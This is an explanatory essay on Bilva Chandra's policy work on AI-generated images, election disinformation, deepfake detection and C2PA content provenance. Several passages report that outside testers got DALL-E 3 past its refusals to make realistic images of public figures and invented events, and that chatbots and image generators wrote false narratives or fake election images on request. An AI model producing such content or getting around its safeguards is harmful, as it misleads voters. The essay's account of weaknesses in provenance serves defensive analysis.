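# Bilva Chandra on Generative AI, Disinformation and Election Integrity

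## Chandra's work and the idea of content authenticity

Bilva Chandra is an AI safety and policy specialist who works on synthetic content: images, video, audio or text that algorithms, including AI, have generated or significantly altered. This includes deepfakes, which depict a person or event realistically but falsely. Synthetic content can feed misinformation, which is false content whatever the intent, and disinformation, which people spread to deceive. Chandra mainly asks what a society should do once it accepts that nobody can stop all such content at the source. Elections are one of the main concerns. The answer centres on content authenticity, meaning transparent and accessible information about an item's origin, context and authorship. It applies to ordinary photographs as well as AI images.

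### Career and main texts

Chandra has a master's degree in security studies and came to the subject through work at technology companies. At LinkedIn, Chandra led work on election integrity and on countering influence operations, which are organised and usually covert attempts, often by a state, to shape what a population believes or does. Chandra then led product safety for DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, and was later a technology and security policy fellow at RAND, an American policy research institute, until December 2023. Chandra next joined the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency, as a senior AI policy adviser, and ran the synthetic media work of the US AI Safety Institute.

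Chandra then moved to Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Mona Kasra's *Insights from the Visual Generative AI and Propaganda Convening* (2024), a University of Virginia report on a September 2024 meeting, already lists Chandra as a participant with that affiliation. According to the International Journalism Festival's speaker page, *Bilva Chandra*, Chandra now leads responsibility research for multimodal models, which handle several kinds of media, and for world models such as Genie 3, which generate simulated environments.

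Most of Chandra's public argument appears in five texts from 2024, only two of which are Chandra's alone. The fullest statement is Chandra's *Analyzing Harms from AI-Generated Images and Safeguarding Online Authenticity* (2024), which RAND published on 13 March in a series for perspectives on current policy issues. The essay draws on other people's research and journalism and includes no original experiment. Chandra wrote it at RAND but had moved to NIST by the time it appeared. The essay gives NIST the leading role in setting standards, but the proposals are Chandra's, and Chandra's employment at NIST and Google DeepMind does not mean that either has adopted them.

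Chandra co-authored two RAND papers published in April 2024. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Threats to Information Integrity and Potential Policy Responses*, Helmus and Chandra (2024) review the threats and policy options but deliberately avoid specific recommendations, so Chandra does not necessarily support every proposal in the paper. The other paper, written with three co-authors, covers threats to the 2024 US presidential election.

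NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* followed in November. The agency's catalogue credits it to Chandra, Dunietz and four colleagues (2024), listing Chandra first. But it is an agency document that incorporates public feedback and needed an editorial board's approval, and it surveys techniques without advocating any of them. The last text, Chandra's own short essay in the University of Virginia report, is more guarded than the March paper.

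### How image generators work, and how people can mark images

The first AI images to startle the public came from generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN pairs two neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples. The generator makes an image, the discriminator rates how convincing it is, and the generator improves in response over many rounds. In February 2019, the site ThisPersonDoesNotExist.com began showing visitors realistic portraits of people who had never existed. Chandra points to their obvious use in scams.

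By the time Chandra wrote, most commercial tools used diffusion models, which produce better and more varied pictures. During training, software gradually adds random noise to real images, and the model learns to reverse the process. To make a new picture, the model starts with noise and removes a little at a time until an image emerges. A text encoder, which links words with visual concepts, guides each step towards the user's description. DALL-E, Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen let anyone who could type a sentence use this method.

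An image's provenance is its recorded origin and editing history. NIST distinguishes several ways of attaching or retrieving this record, largely by where the information is stored.

A watermark is part of the content itself. It may be visible, like the logo across a stock photograph, or hidden, as when software slightly alters certain pixels or adds a pattern to the noise from which a diffusion model starts. A hidden watermark needs a detector, and every detector makes some errors. Metadata is stored alongside the content, either in the same file or in an outside database, and can hold much more information, such as the author, the time and place, and the editing tool. It is also easier to lose, because anyone who copies a file can change or delete its metadata. Chandra notes that most social media platforms strip it from uploaded pictures, largely for privacy reasons.

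A hash is a short code that software computes from a file without changing the file. Even the smallest edit to a file completely changes its cryptographic hash, so this kind of hash can identify only exact copies. A perceptual hash stays roughly the same after compression or a change in brightness, so it can also find near-copies. Either kind is useful only if somebody has already recorded the item's hash. Hashing therefore works well for known terrorist material, which platforms can block by sharing lists of hashes, but much less well for a newly made picture.

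Digital signatures protect against a forger who changes a file and replaces its hash with a new one. The signer uses a secret key to sign the content and its metadata together, and anyone with the matching public key can check that neither has changed since. NIST likens this to notarisation, because a valid signature confirms that the signer attested to the record, but the metadata may still be wrong. C2PA, an open standard from the industry's Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, combines several of these methods to attach signed provenance records to media.

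All of this differs from detection, which means judging from the content itself, or from signals that remain in it, whether it is synthetic.

### Why Chandra doubts that prevention can be complete

The March 2024 paper is mostly an argument about what to do when safeguards leak, and it starts with the places where they leak.

Developers train image models on enormous collections of pictures from the internet, and their main safety measure at that stage is to filter out the harmful ones. Chandra objects that filtering forces a trade-off. A strict filter removes so much that the model gets worse at its legitimate job, while a loose one lets harmful material through. Harmful material did get through in LAION-5B, an open dataset that developers have used to train models such as Stable Diffusion. NIST says its makers tried to remove sexually explicit and harmful content, but in 2023 the Stanford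 Internet Observatory found hundreds of images of confirmed child sexual abuse in it.

Better filters would not fully solve the problem, because a model can combine concepts it learned from separate, harmless images. NIST calls this compositional generation. Even a model trained on a perfectly clean dataset may produce harmful output that resembles nothing in the data. This seems to me the strongest argument against relying on filters, since more money and care would not remove the difficulty.

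Openly released models raise a simpler problem. Anyone can download them and remove their safeguards or retrain them for purposes the developer forbids, and the developer can't enforce its rules on copies that run on other people's computers. Soon after Stable Diffusion's release in 2022, a large online group called Unstable Diffusion began using the model with weaker safeguards to make sexual content. Chandra grants that openness also has benefits, including wider access for researchers who want to make models safer.

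Services that keep the model on their own machines have more control because they can block particular words in a request or use classifiers, models that sort requests and finished images into acceptable and unacceptable. Keyword lists are crude because many words have both harmful and innocent uses. Classifiers do better, though NIST notes that their operators must still choose between more false alarms and more misses. Chandra cites the outside testers of DALL-E 3, who found in 2023 that people could get around its refusals on disinformation and obtain realistic pictures of public figures and invented events.

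Another of Chandra's examples, a fake image of the Pentagon on fire that briefly went viral in May 2023, is weaker. Chandra presents it as having spread despite keyword safeguards but does not identify the tool that produced it. The episode is therefore evidence that fakes can spread quickly, but not that any particular filter failed.

The more basic objection is that the harm in an image often depends on facts outside it. Lack of consent defines nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), whether real or synthetic, and consent is rarely visible in a picture. Deception also depends on context. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes a campaign that often used AI-generated personas, profile photos and videos of people talking to the camera. There is little basis for a filter to refuse a picture of a pleasant-looking stranger, which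 becomes harmful only when someone attaches it to a false identity. Chandra calls the attempt to infer context "practically an impossible task". That is probably too strong as a general claim, since better classifiers can analyze more of a request and more of an image, though they still cannot determine what the user will do with the result.

Company practice in 2026 suggests that safeguards still miss some abuse. In June, an investigator at OpenAI described the team's job as catching abuse that the company's other systems had missed. The same month, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reported that the company had banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, likely from China, after their operators had used its models. Both sources concern OpenAI's products in general, and neither gives a failure rate for image or video safeguards, so they don't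 show whether those safeguards have improved since Chandra wrote.

Chandra concludes that there is no foolproof way to make image models entirely safe. Chandra still wants developers to work on safety throughout development, beginning with the training data.

### From prevention to disclosure

Chandra reasons that if some harmful images will circulate anyway, policy should help people find out where images come from. Images matter because people tend to react to them more viscerally than to text, and because an image can make the statement beside it seem more truthful. After Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023, AI-generated images of crowds and of children amid explosions spread widely, rarely with a label. Knowing who made such an image, and with what tool, would help viewers judge it. Chandra also hopes that marking images will deter some malicious users from using the tools that mark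 them, and wants technology companies and governments to be responsible for transparency so that users do not have to investigate every suspicious image themselves.

The failure of prevention, though, shows only that something else is necessary, not that disclosure will work. Alternatives to disclosure include quicker removal of harmful content and legal penalties for the people who distribute it. Disclosure helps only if the information reaches the viewer intact and the viewer draws a sensible conclusion from it.

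Chandra's own point about open models makes the first of these difficult. NIST explains that in most watermarking schemes, separate software adds the mark, so a person who controls the code can switch that step off without retraining the model. People who are willing to remove a content filter can remove the watermark too. Chandra replies that disclosures on trusted content would still help the public decide what to believe. This is a better argument, because a news agency can sign its photographs whatever a propagandist does. But it changes the system's purpose from exposing fake pictures to authenticating some genuine ones, and viewers would have to decide what to make of all the genuine pictures that carry no record.

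Chandra concedes that research on authenticity measures and user trust is "not conclusive". In one study that NIST reviewed, provenance information lowered people's trust in manipulated media, as its supporters intend. But when the researchers marked the provenance record as incomplete or false, participants trusted even honest content less than if they had seen no record at all. NIST warns that if this result proves widespread, flawed provenance information could do more harm than none. Other early research found that labels mattered less to people than the story the content told. This evidence is limited, dates from 2024 or earlier, and does not show that disclosure fails. It does mean that a badly implemented system could damage trust in accurate reporting, a risk to weigh against the benefits.

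Chandra's essay in Kasra's report takes more account of this. In March, Chandra had written that authenticity-based solutions could be the most valuable. In the later essay, Chandra calls transparency "just one small part of the puzzle" and asks for research into whether it helps or hurts trust. Chandra also doubts that the line between synthetic and nonsynthetic content will stay meaningful as people use AI for more of their ordinary work. Chandra writes that victims of NCII are already harmed once the image exists, although a reliable provenance record might still help the police identify a victim or support a court case.

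## How generative AI could damage an election

Chandra's own paper treats the 2024 US presidential election mainly as a reason for urgency. *The 2024 U.S. Election, Trust, and Technology* (Posard, Helmus and colleagues, 2024), which Chandra wrote with three RAND colleagues, explains how synthetic content could damage that election. It aims to help officials prepare for what it calls a "perfect storm" of simultaneous threats. The four wrote much of it in late 2023, so it describes the AI tools of that year.

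### Three kinds of election asset

The authors first divide what an election needs into physical, human and reputational assets. Physical assets are the equipment, places and processes of voting, such as machines, ballots and registration databases. Human assets are the people with official duties, from state employees to volunteer poll workers. Reputational assets are the public's perceptions of both and its confidence that the outcome was fair.

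These classes overlap, as the authors admit, but they help show how damage spreads. State and local governments run most of the machinery of American elections, yet a problem in one county can lower confidence across the country. After the 2020 election, for example, people falsely claimed that voting machines made by Dominion had changed or deleted votes. Others falsely accused two Georgia election workers, Ruby Freeman and Shaye Moss, of slipping illegal ballots into the count, and members of the public harassed them. A former Dominion executive went into hiding after receiving death threats. More than two years later, 30 percent of Americans in a Monmouth University survey believed Joe Biden had won because of voter fraud.

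Those claims took hold before ChatGPT existed, so generative AI can only have made an existing problem worse. Posard and colleagues expect it to do so partly by producing realistic text, photographs, audio and video, which may make disinformation more persuasive. AI also lets a small team write enough posts and articles for a large campaign. Foreign governments can use it to hide their authorship, which helps most when few of their staff write fluent English and know American culture. Posard and colleagues also expect propagandists to use AI in messages about abortion, immigration and gun policy, since these issues can rouse some voters and discourage others.

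Helmus and Chandra describe the threat in similar terms. They say the trouble began before ChatGPT, with what RAND researchers call "truth decay", the declining role of facts and analysis in public life. They add that people may misuse generative AI without realizing it, and that it could empower dangerous non-state groups.

### A fictional attack, step by step

Posard and colleagues wrote two scenarios for officials to use in exercises and warn that neither is a prediction. In the first, the incumbent, Incum Bent, has a small but growing lead over Chall Enger. Some of Enger's supporters already suspect that the other side will steal the election.

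Russian intelligence then releases a trove of emails that hackers stole from Bent's staff months earlier. Most are genuine and dull, but officers have inserted several forgeries in which staffers appear to discuss manipulating the results in Ohio and Pennsylvania. News organisations report on the forgeries even though the FBI has concluded that they are fake. AI could help a forger imitate a staffer's prose, but this step is possible without it.

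Next in the scenario, workers at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll operation in St Petersburg, run fake American accounts and use ChatGPT to write natural-sounding tweets promoting reports that all the emails are real. ChatGPT makes the work cheaper and the English better, but it does not make a new kind of operation possible. RAND researchers had already found many suspect Twitter accounts with the hallmarks of a Russian campaign in 2020. In the scenario, a research institution exposes the fake accounts, but hardly anyone notices.

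Iranian hackers do the most direct harm to voting, and they don't need generative AI to do it. They break into registration databases in the same two states and delete the records of about 20 percent of the voters in Enger's party. On Election Day, some of these people learn they are not on the rolls. They can cast provisional ballots, which officials will check against backup records, but word spreads that polling places are turning Enger's voters away. Iran's fake accounts and Enger's angry supporters both call it fraud.

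Finally, a grainy video appears to show election workers throwing ballots into a trash can. Nobody knows where it was filmed, but people post that it was in Philadelphia, and the video goes viral. A heading at this point in the paper mentions AI-generated imagery, but the authors never say that AI made the video, which could have been staged with a phone and a few props.

This last step resembles real events. According to The Cairo Review's *The Future of Democracy in the Age of Deepfakes*, fake videos linked to Russia circulated during the 2024 election, purporting to show an official destroying ballots marked for Trump. This account doesn't establish that anyone used AI to make them.

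AI has a clearer role in the second scenario. After cyberattacks shut down water utilities in two swing states, thousands of accounts share AI-generated audio of a supposed call between the president, governors and emergency officials. The speakers seem to discuss how many ballots they can collect from people who don't turn up to vote. Meanwhile, activists deliver flyers falsely announcing that officials have postponed the election. The flyers may keep people from voting without changing anyone's opinion of a candidate, and an ordinary printer can produce them.

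### What the early studies measured

Posard and colleagues cite four tests to show that AI would help propagandists. The tests used tools that are now several generations old, and none of the tests measured votes.

Two of the tests measured whether AI models would produce disinformation on request. NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of websites, asked ChatGPT 3.5 to write up 100 false narratives from its catalogue, and it wrote 80 of them. When NewsGuard repeated the test with GPT-4 a few months later, the model produced all 100, without disclaimers. Logically, a company that designs tools against misinformation, tested image generators. DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion accepted more than 85 percent of its prompts for pictures supporting false narratives, including people stuffing ballot boxes and stealing boxes of ballots. But Logically's *New research reveals scale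 of threat posed by AI-generated images* describes the image quality as "relatively poor at this stage". The test therefore shows that the filters were weak, but gives little evidence of whether the pictures would have fooled anyone.

The other two tests involved readers. Researchers at Georgetown and Stanford took the main ideas of Russian and Iranian propaganda about the Middle East and had GPT-3 write new material from them. Both the original propaganda and the GPT-3 text significantly influenced participants' opinions. This is evidence that GPT-3's text can persuade people, and it suggests that a government could use a language model to do some of its propagandists' writing. The other study compared tweets by GPT-3 with tweets by people, and participants were 3 percent less likely to identify a tweet as false if GPT-3 had written it. The difference is small, and the study measured belief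 in a single claim, which is only one part of persuasion.

Election deepfakes remain easy to produce. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests that the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, ran between February and October 2026. Popular chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but the researchers found significant flaws in their safeguards, including those against fake election images.

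### The forecast for 2024

Posard and colleagues wrote that, without significant government regulation or self-regulation by industry, the 2024 election would "almost certainly not be spared" the use of AI to spread falsehoods and build support for them. That modest prediction came true when a Democratic consultant commissioned a deepfake of Biden. The consultant later said the aim was to raise alarms about AI. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant $6 million and that the consultant also faced criminal charges in New Hampshire.

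Many people had feared much worse. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at the University of California, Berkeley, said the nightmare was a bombshell fake released within a day of the election. That didn't happen, and neither did the wider wave of targeted deepfakes. Falsehoods about vote counting, mail-in ballots and voting machines did go viral, but PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* attributes most of this to methods that did not need AI.

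Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, political scientists at Purdue University who track political deepfakes, reached a similar view in an essay for Kasra's report. Many or most of the deepfakes they saw were satire or entertainment, and many of the prominent ones flattered a politician. They found no decisive deepfake. But they are reluctant to call the threat overblown, because lawmakers, platforms and campaigners had reacted to the warnings, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. They also point out that people can share screenshots of satirical images without the context, and that local elections get less scrutiny.

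The best-known case of a deepfake that may have decided an election comes from Slovakia. Two days before the 2023 parliamentary election, a fake recording appeared in which the pro-European candidate Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss electoral fraud with a journalist. Šimečka's rival, Robert Fico, won, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the recording decided the result. *Beyond the deepfake hype*, an article in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, questions whether it did and draws attention to politicians' own role in amplifying misinformation.

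### Why a flood of fakes may change few votes

*Don't Panic Yet*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, makes the fullest case that people overestimated the effects. It argues that a fake can change a vote only if a voter sees it and is persuaded by it. Voters' attention is limited, and campaigns already compete for it. Those who do see the fake probably have a long-standing party loyalty and a few trusted sources of news, which make them harder to persuade.

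Research on ordinary campaigning suggests that the last step is very hard. One analysis the essay cites combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections and found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. In another study, a campaign showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months and produced only small differences in turnout. When researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election, they detected no effect on turnout, views of the candidates or the election's perceived legitimacy.

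The essay also argues that demand limits misinformation more than supply does. Most exposure to false content is among a narrow fringe with strong motives to seek it out, and the internet already has plenty for them. Higher production quality adds little, because a crude fake or an old photograph with a false caption is often good enough. The source matters more than the quality. A shaky phone video from the BBC will have more influence than a polished one from a stranger, because people trust the BBC to have checked it.

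This is a strong argument against the idea that more and better fakes must change more votes. It is weaker against the flyers in the RAND scenario, because a voter who believes the wrong election date may miss the vote even if their political opinions haven't changed. A small average effect can also matter in a very close race. The essay acknowledges that AI-generated content could have a larger effect where little other information circulates.

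Chatbots raise a separate problem because they can answer a person's objections one by one. *Don't Panic Yet* reviews experiments from 2024 and 2025 in which conversations with language models reduced belief in conspiracy theories, eased concerns about HPV vaccination and increased support for climate action. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that AI could be as persuasive per person as human persuaders when participants had to engage with it, but that traditional campaign methods were much easier to scale. Most of these experiments moved people towards well-supported positions. In the conspiracy study, the model did not reduce belief in conspiracies that had really happened, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra programme. It is still unclear whether chatbots are as good at promoting falsehoods. The participants were also paid volunteers who might not have had such conversations otherwise.

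That last objection may be losing force. In the eight-country survey from 2024 that the essay cites, only 7 percent of people used generative AI for political news and information. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that one in five American voters in a survey planned to use AI to look into a race on their midterm ballot, and about two in five had already received election details through an AI search summary. The surveys covered different people and different questions, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate, but they suggest that a campaign may no longer have to pay to bring voters to a chatbot. Political groups in the US have begun advising candidates on how to influence chatbots' answers about them.

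Most of this evidence comes from wealthy democracies. Samuel Woolley, who studies disinformation at the University of Pittsburgh, had already objected to this limited focus at the September 2024 meeting in Virginia. According to Kasra, Woolley argued that studies finding little effect rely on limited, controlled data and overlook the "majority world", where AI-driven disinformation has sometimes had deadly consequences. Woolley also said that platforms use the lack of measurable impact to excuse weak moderation. Impact is hard to measure partly because much propaganda travels through private chats on apps such as WhatsApp, where people trust the friend or relative who forwards it and researchers see very little.

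Graphika's *Deepfakes, Noise, and Doubt* gives some support to this view. Graphika, a company that tracks influence operations, spent six weeks monitoring campaigns against elections in Bangladesh, Colombia and Tibet. In all three, operators used AI to make videos, write in local languages, and coordinate posts from many fake accounts. This shows that AI had become a routine tool for influence operations well beyond the West, though the findings cover how the operations worked and do not establish how many votes they changed.

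### AI in American elections since 2024

The off-year elections of 2025 provided small early examples. Andrew Cuomo, then running for mayor of New York, briefly posted a deepfake ad that attacked Zohran Mamdani with racist stereotypes. Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) describes how somebody in Utah posted an AI-generated image of false election results before the polls had closed, and the lieutenant governor had to warn voters about it. The Utah image is closer to the RAND paper's concerns because it targeted confidence in the vote count.

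Both RAND scenarios begin with foreign attackers, but much of the visible AI content in the 2026 midterms came from American campaigns and their supporters, often under their own names. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes an ad by the Senate Republicans' campaign arm in which James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, appears to speak into the camera, though he never filmed it. A Republican political action committee later spent six figures on a campaign with another fake Talarico, singing in a dress. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) reported that by June, campaigns were using AI almost exclusively to attack opponents, a marked change from the flattering deepfakes that Schiff and Schiff saw in 2024.

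Spending on AI-generated political ads rose from $50,000 in the 2024 cycle to more than $137 million by October 2026, according to a Wesleyan Media Project count reported by Xinhua, China's state news agency. The project, an American group that tracks political advertising, had identified 220 such ads and thought the new figure was almost certainly too low. Much of the AI content carried no disclosure. But the total covers AI-generated advertising in general, so it doesn't measure how much campaigns spent on deception.

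Foreign governments were active too. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes Russian operatives spreading invented claims about Democratic candidates, AI-manipulated videos of celebrities and posts that impersonated real news outlets. Researchers recognised most of these tactics from earlier elections. An Iranian operation better illustrates the RAND authors' point about concealment. Ahmed reports that its operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Some editors published them. OpenAI eventually detected and stopped the operation.

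These attempts met a weaker defence than the RAND authors had hoped for. DiMolfetta (2026) found in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* that cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners had declined before the midterms. The evidence from 2026, which consists of ads, spending and exposed operations, shows that the use of AI rose sharply after 2024 but includes no estimate of how many votes changed.

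### Lost trust and the liar's dividend

An election can also be damaged without any votes changing, if the losing side refuses to believe the result. The Brennan Center judged that AI did not disrupt the 2024 election but that its misuse was eroding public trust over time. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, had made the same distinction shortly before the election, describing the risk as "more akin to a cancer than a heart attack" (Atlantic Council, 2024).

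A slow effect like this is hard to measure, partly because trust was falling long before anyone could blame generative AI. Posard and colleagues cite Gallup surveys in which 92 percent of Republicans were confident in the accuracy of US elections in 2006, 55 percent in 2016 and 40 percent in 2022. Democrats' confidence rose from 66 percent in 2006 to 85 percent in 2016, and was 85 percent again in 2022. Anyone attributing a later fall to deepfakes would have to separate their effect from that partisan trend.

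AI could reduce trust even when nobody makes a fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit that liars gain once the public knows that convincing fakes exist. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* applies the idea to politicians, who may be able to keep their support after a scandal by dismissing a true story as fake. In 2024, Trump accused the Harris campaign of using AI to fake a crowd, although the photographs were real.

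Chandra had warned in March 2024 that the era of treating images as "proof" was rapidly changing. Excessive doubt may be a bigger problem than gullibility. *Don't Panic Yet* cites a 2025 analysis of more than 194,000 participants across 40 countries, which found that people were good at recognising false news but too sceptical of true news. If that holds for pictures and video, constant warnings about deepfakes could make genuine evidence easier to dismiss. Removing fakes would not have solved the Harris campaign's problem, because it needed a way to prove that its own photograph was genuine.

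## Why detection falls short and what C2PA can add

The Harris campaign could have run its crowd photograph through a deepfake detector. In the March 2024 paper, Chandra says such tools are promising but gives three reasons not to rely on them.

### The case against relying on detectors

The first reason detection falls short is that detectors have to keep improving as generators and the people evading detection improve. Making a detector public can also help people evade it. NIST describes this problem for watermark detectors, where someone with unlimited access can keep altering a file and testing it until the detector no longer flags it.

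Detectors are also fragile. In 2023 Bellingcat, an investigative journalism group, tested Optic's detection tool AI or Not. The tool identified real and AI-generated images quite accurately, but its accuracy fell sharply on AI images that were both photorealistic and compressed. Social media platforms generally compress uploaded pictures, so the tool did worst on the kind of copy most voters would see. The test covered only one tool and doesn't establish how accurate today's detectors are.

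Chandra's third objection is that even a very good detector would give people only a probability, and they would still have to work out how far to trust the picture. This answers an argument by the chief executive of Reality Defender, which sells a detector, that provenance and watermarks are weaker because they need companies to opt in, whereas a detector can examine any file.

Looking harder at a picture is unlikely to help people tell whether it is real. The psychologist Sophie Nightingale, whose research Kasra summarises, found that people struggle to identify AI-generated content even after training. Their accuracy is often around 50 percent, particularly on faces, which is no better than guessing if half the faces are fake. People also often rate faces from GANs as more trustworthy than real ones.

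A detector's probability is hard to interpret because the share of its flags that are correct depends on what share of the images are fake. In an invented example, a detector catches 95 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of real images. A platform runs it on 10,000 images, of which 100 are fake. It flags 95 of the fakes and 495 of the 9,900 real images, so only 95 of its 590 flags, or about 16 percent, are correct. If half of the 10,000 images were fake, it would flag 4,750 fakes and 250 real images, and 95 percent of its flags would be correct. In general, if *p* is the share of images that are fake, the share of flags that are correct is 0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)).

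A platform that scans every upload is probably closer to the first case, while a fact-checker who mostly receives pictures people already suspect may be closer to the second. This fits NIST's view that detectors may suit analysts at platforms or specialist organisations better than the general public.

### How C2PA builds a record

Provenance avoids some of this guesswork because the person or tool that makes a file can record its origin at the time. Chandra considers provenance generally more robust than detection. Version 2.3 of C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, came out in December 2025 and explains how to build such a record. Version 2.4 followed in April 2026.

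The record begins with assertions, which are statements about the file. A camera might include its model and a thumbnail of the photograph. At least one assertion must indicate whether the tool created the file or opened an existing one for editing. According to C2PA's implementation guidance, a tool that creates new content must also identify the type of source, so that software can distinguish a photograph from the output of an AI model.

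Another assertion ties the record to this file. The software computes a cryptographic hash of the file's bytes, excluding the space the record will occupy, and stores the result. C2PA calls this a hard binding.

The software then lists the assertions in a claim, along with a hash of each one, and signs the claim with a private key. If anyone changes an assertion afterwards, its hash will no longer match the one in the signed claim. The assertions, claim and signature together make up a manifest, which C2PA also calls a Content Credential. The software can embed the manifest in the file or store it elsewhere.

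Suppose a newspaper then crops the photograph in editing software that supports C2PA. The software checks the old manifest and writes a new one with a description of the crop and a hash of the cropped file. The new manifest lists the original photograph as an "ingredient", links to the earlier manifest and records whether that manifest passed its checks. A video can have many ingredients, each with its own history. Later viewers can follow the links back and check the old signatures, but they can't recompute a source file's hash without the file, so they rely on the software's earlier check for that step.

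To read all this, the viewer needs a validator, which is software that checks the signature, the assertions and the file's hash, and then looks up the authority that issued the signer's certificate. A manifest with sound cryptography can be "valid" even if the validator doesn't recognise that authority, but it is "trusted" only if the certificate traces back to an authority on the validator's list. The statements in a trusted manifest may still be wrong.

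### One image from generator to platform

Somebody might use a generator that supports C2PA to make a picture of a polling station with chained doors. A viewer who gets the original file can run a validator to learn which tool signed it, that AI created it, and that nobody has changed the picture since.

The maker then opens the picture in an editor without C2PA, writes the name of a real town above the doors and saves it. Chandra wrote that the metadata here would show only the origin of the first image, not the later editing. The editing history would indeed be missing, but Chandra leaves out the hash. If the editor keeps the old manifest, its hash no longer matches the file, and the specification requires a validator to reject the manifest with the error code "assertion.dataHash.mismatch". The viewer learns that the file has changed since the generator signed it, but not what changed or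 who changed it. If the editor discards the manifest, the viewer doesn't learn that AI was involved.

Someone could later open the altered picture in a C2PA editor and sign a new manifest, which would match the file and could pass every check on it. The software should have recorded that the earlier manifest failed or that the picture had none, but the record still wouldn't show who added the town's name.

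Someone can also change some information without causing a mismatch, because the specification lets software leave certain metadata out of the hash, partly so that people can remove private details later. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, changed the location recorded in a photograph from a Google Pixel 10 Pro, and the validator they used displayed the false location without detecting the change. Such a change could matter a good deal for a picture that supposedly shows a particular polling station.

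Finally, the maker posts the picture on a platform that strips metadata. Viewers there find no manifest, so they get no warning of a mismatch. A missing manifest doesn't show that the picture is fake, because many genuine photographs have none either. Chandra mentions one tool that could still help, Google's "about this image". It shows when Google first indexed a picture and where else it appears online, but it doesn't collect evidence of tampering.

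To guard against this, the generator could have hidden an identifier in the pixels as a watermark. If the watermark survived the editing and compression, a suitable tool could read the identifier and find the original manifest in an online repository. The hash would still not match, but the viewer would learn that the picture began as an AI image. If the manifest included a thumbnail, the viewer could also see that the original had no town's name on it.

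### Combining methods without creating false trust

NIST sees value in combining watermarks with signed metadata, since a robust hidden watermark is likely to survive on platforms that strip the metadata. It suggests several layers of defence for uses that need high accuracy, which it says could include election security.

Microsoft, which helped found C2PA, tested this idea in *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers concluded that linking a secure manifest to a hidden watermark is the most promising way to give the public results it can rely on. They found perceptual hashes useful for manual investigations but not dependable enough for public use. They also expect that advanced attackers, such as governments, could defeat all three methods. Combining the methods should therefore help most against careless or unskilled forgers, and less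 against the state-backed operations that worry election officials.

A record can also mislead people even when the technology works. NIST warns of a "false sense of trust" when someone takes legitimate content out of context. A signed photograph of election workers throwing away spare blank ballots would pass every check, even with a caption calling it fraud. The C2PA specification also mentions the "picture-of-picture attack", in which the camera photographs another picture instead of a real scene.

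The technology doesn't always work, either. Golaszewski and colleagues describe how a photographer, Adam Horshack, got a Nikon camera to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one validator still reported the signature as valid and another reported it as invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. This is partly because the C2PA specification makes online certificate checks optional to protect privacy, since a check can reveal which file somebody is examining.

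C2PA records can also expire. An image from a C2PA pilot by Arizona's secretary of state passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. Federal law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for high-stakes uses such as journalism or legal evidence.

Krawetz works at Hacker Factor, which publishes a rival signing scheme, so the team has some stake in the outcome. But its examples are specific, and others can check them by running the same files through the same validators. The team and Microsoft also disagree about C2PA's certification programme. Young and colleagues say that it now enforces security levels for signing certificates, while Golaszewski and colleagues object that it certifies products largely on their makers' word, without examining the source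 code. Both could be true, since a camera might deserve a high-security certificate while the software that reads its pictures is unreliable. The critics add that version 2.3 adopted some of their suggestions but version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns.

### Adoption, cost, privacy and repression

Chandra's main worry about provenance in March 2024 was that too few organisations would use it. Ideally, cameras, editing programs, news sites and social platforms would all make records that the others could read. Chandra calls this "a Herculean undertaking" and asks that AI image generators and social media platforms at least share a common standard. A common standard would have helped in the polling station example if the maker had posted the picture without editing it. It would do little about openly released generators whose users don't want a record.

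Adoption has grown since then. In late 2024, NIST thought that most of the methods it reviewed might be years from widespread use on mobile devices. In January 2026, Young and colleagues listed the Pixel 10 and cameras from Nikon, Leica and Canon as devices with C2PA. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined C2PA's steering committee in 2024, and TikTok joined in July 2026.

Some platforms show part of the record. PetaPixel's *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024) describes a "captured with a camera" notice that YouTube introduced for some videos, with numerous caveats. In February 2026 C2PA announced that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of its standard. This is the coalition's own count of organisations, which can belong to C2PA without attaching a record to every image or keeping the records that arrive, so it doesn't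 measure how many pictures reach viewers with their records intact. In 2026 Young and colleagues were still urging platforms to preserve the details of edits and let users download the full manifest, so platforms presumably did not yet do this routinely.

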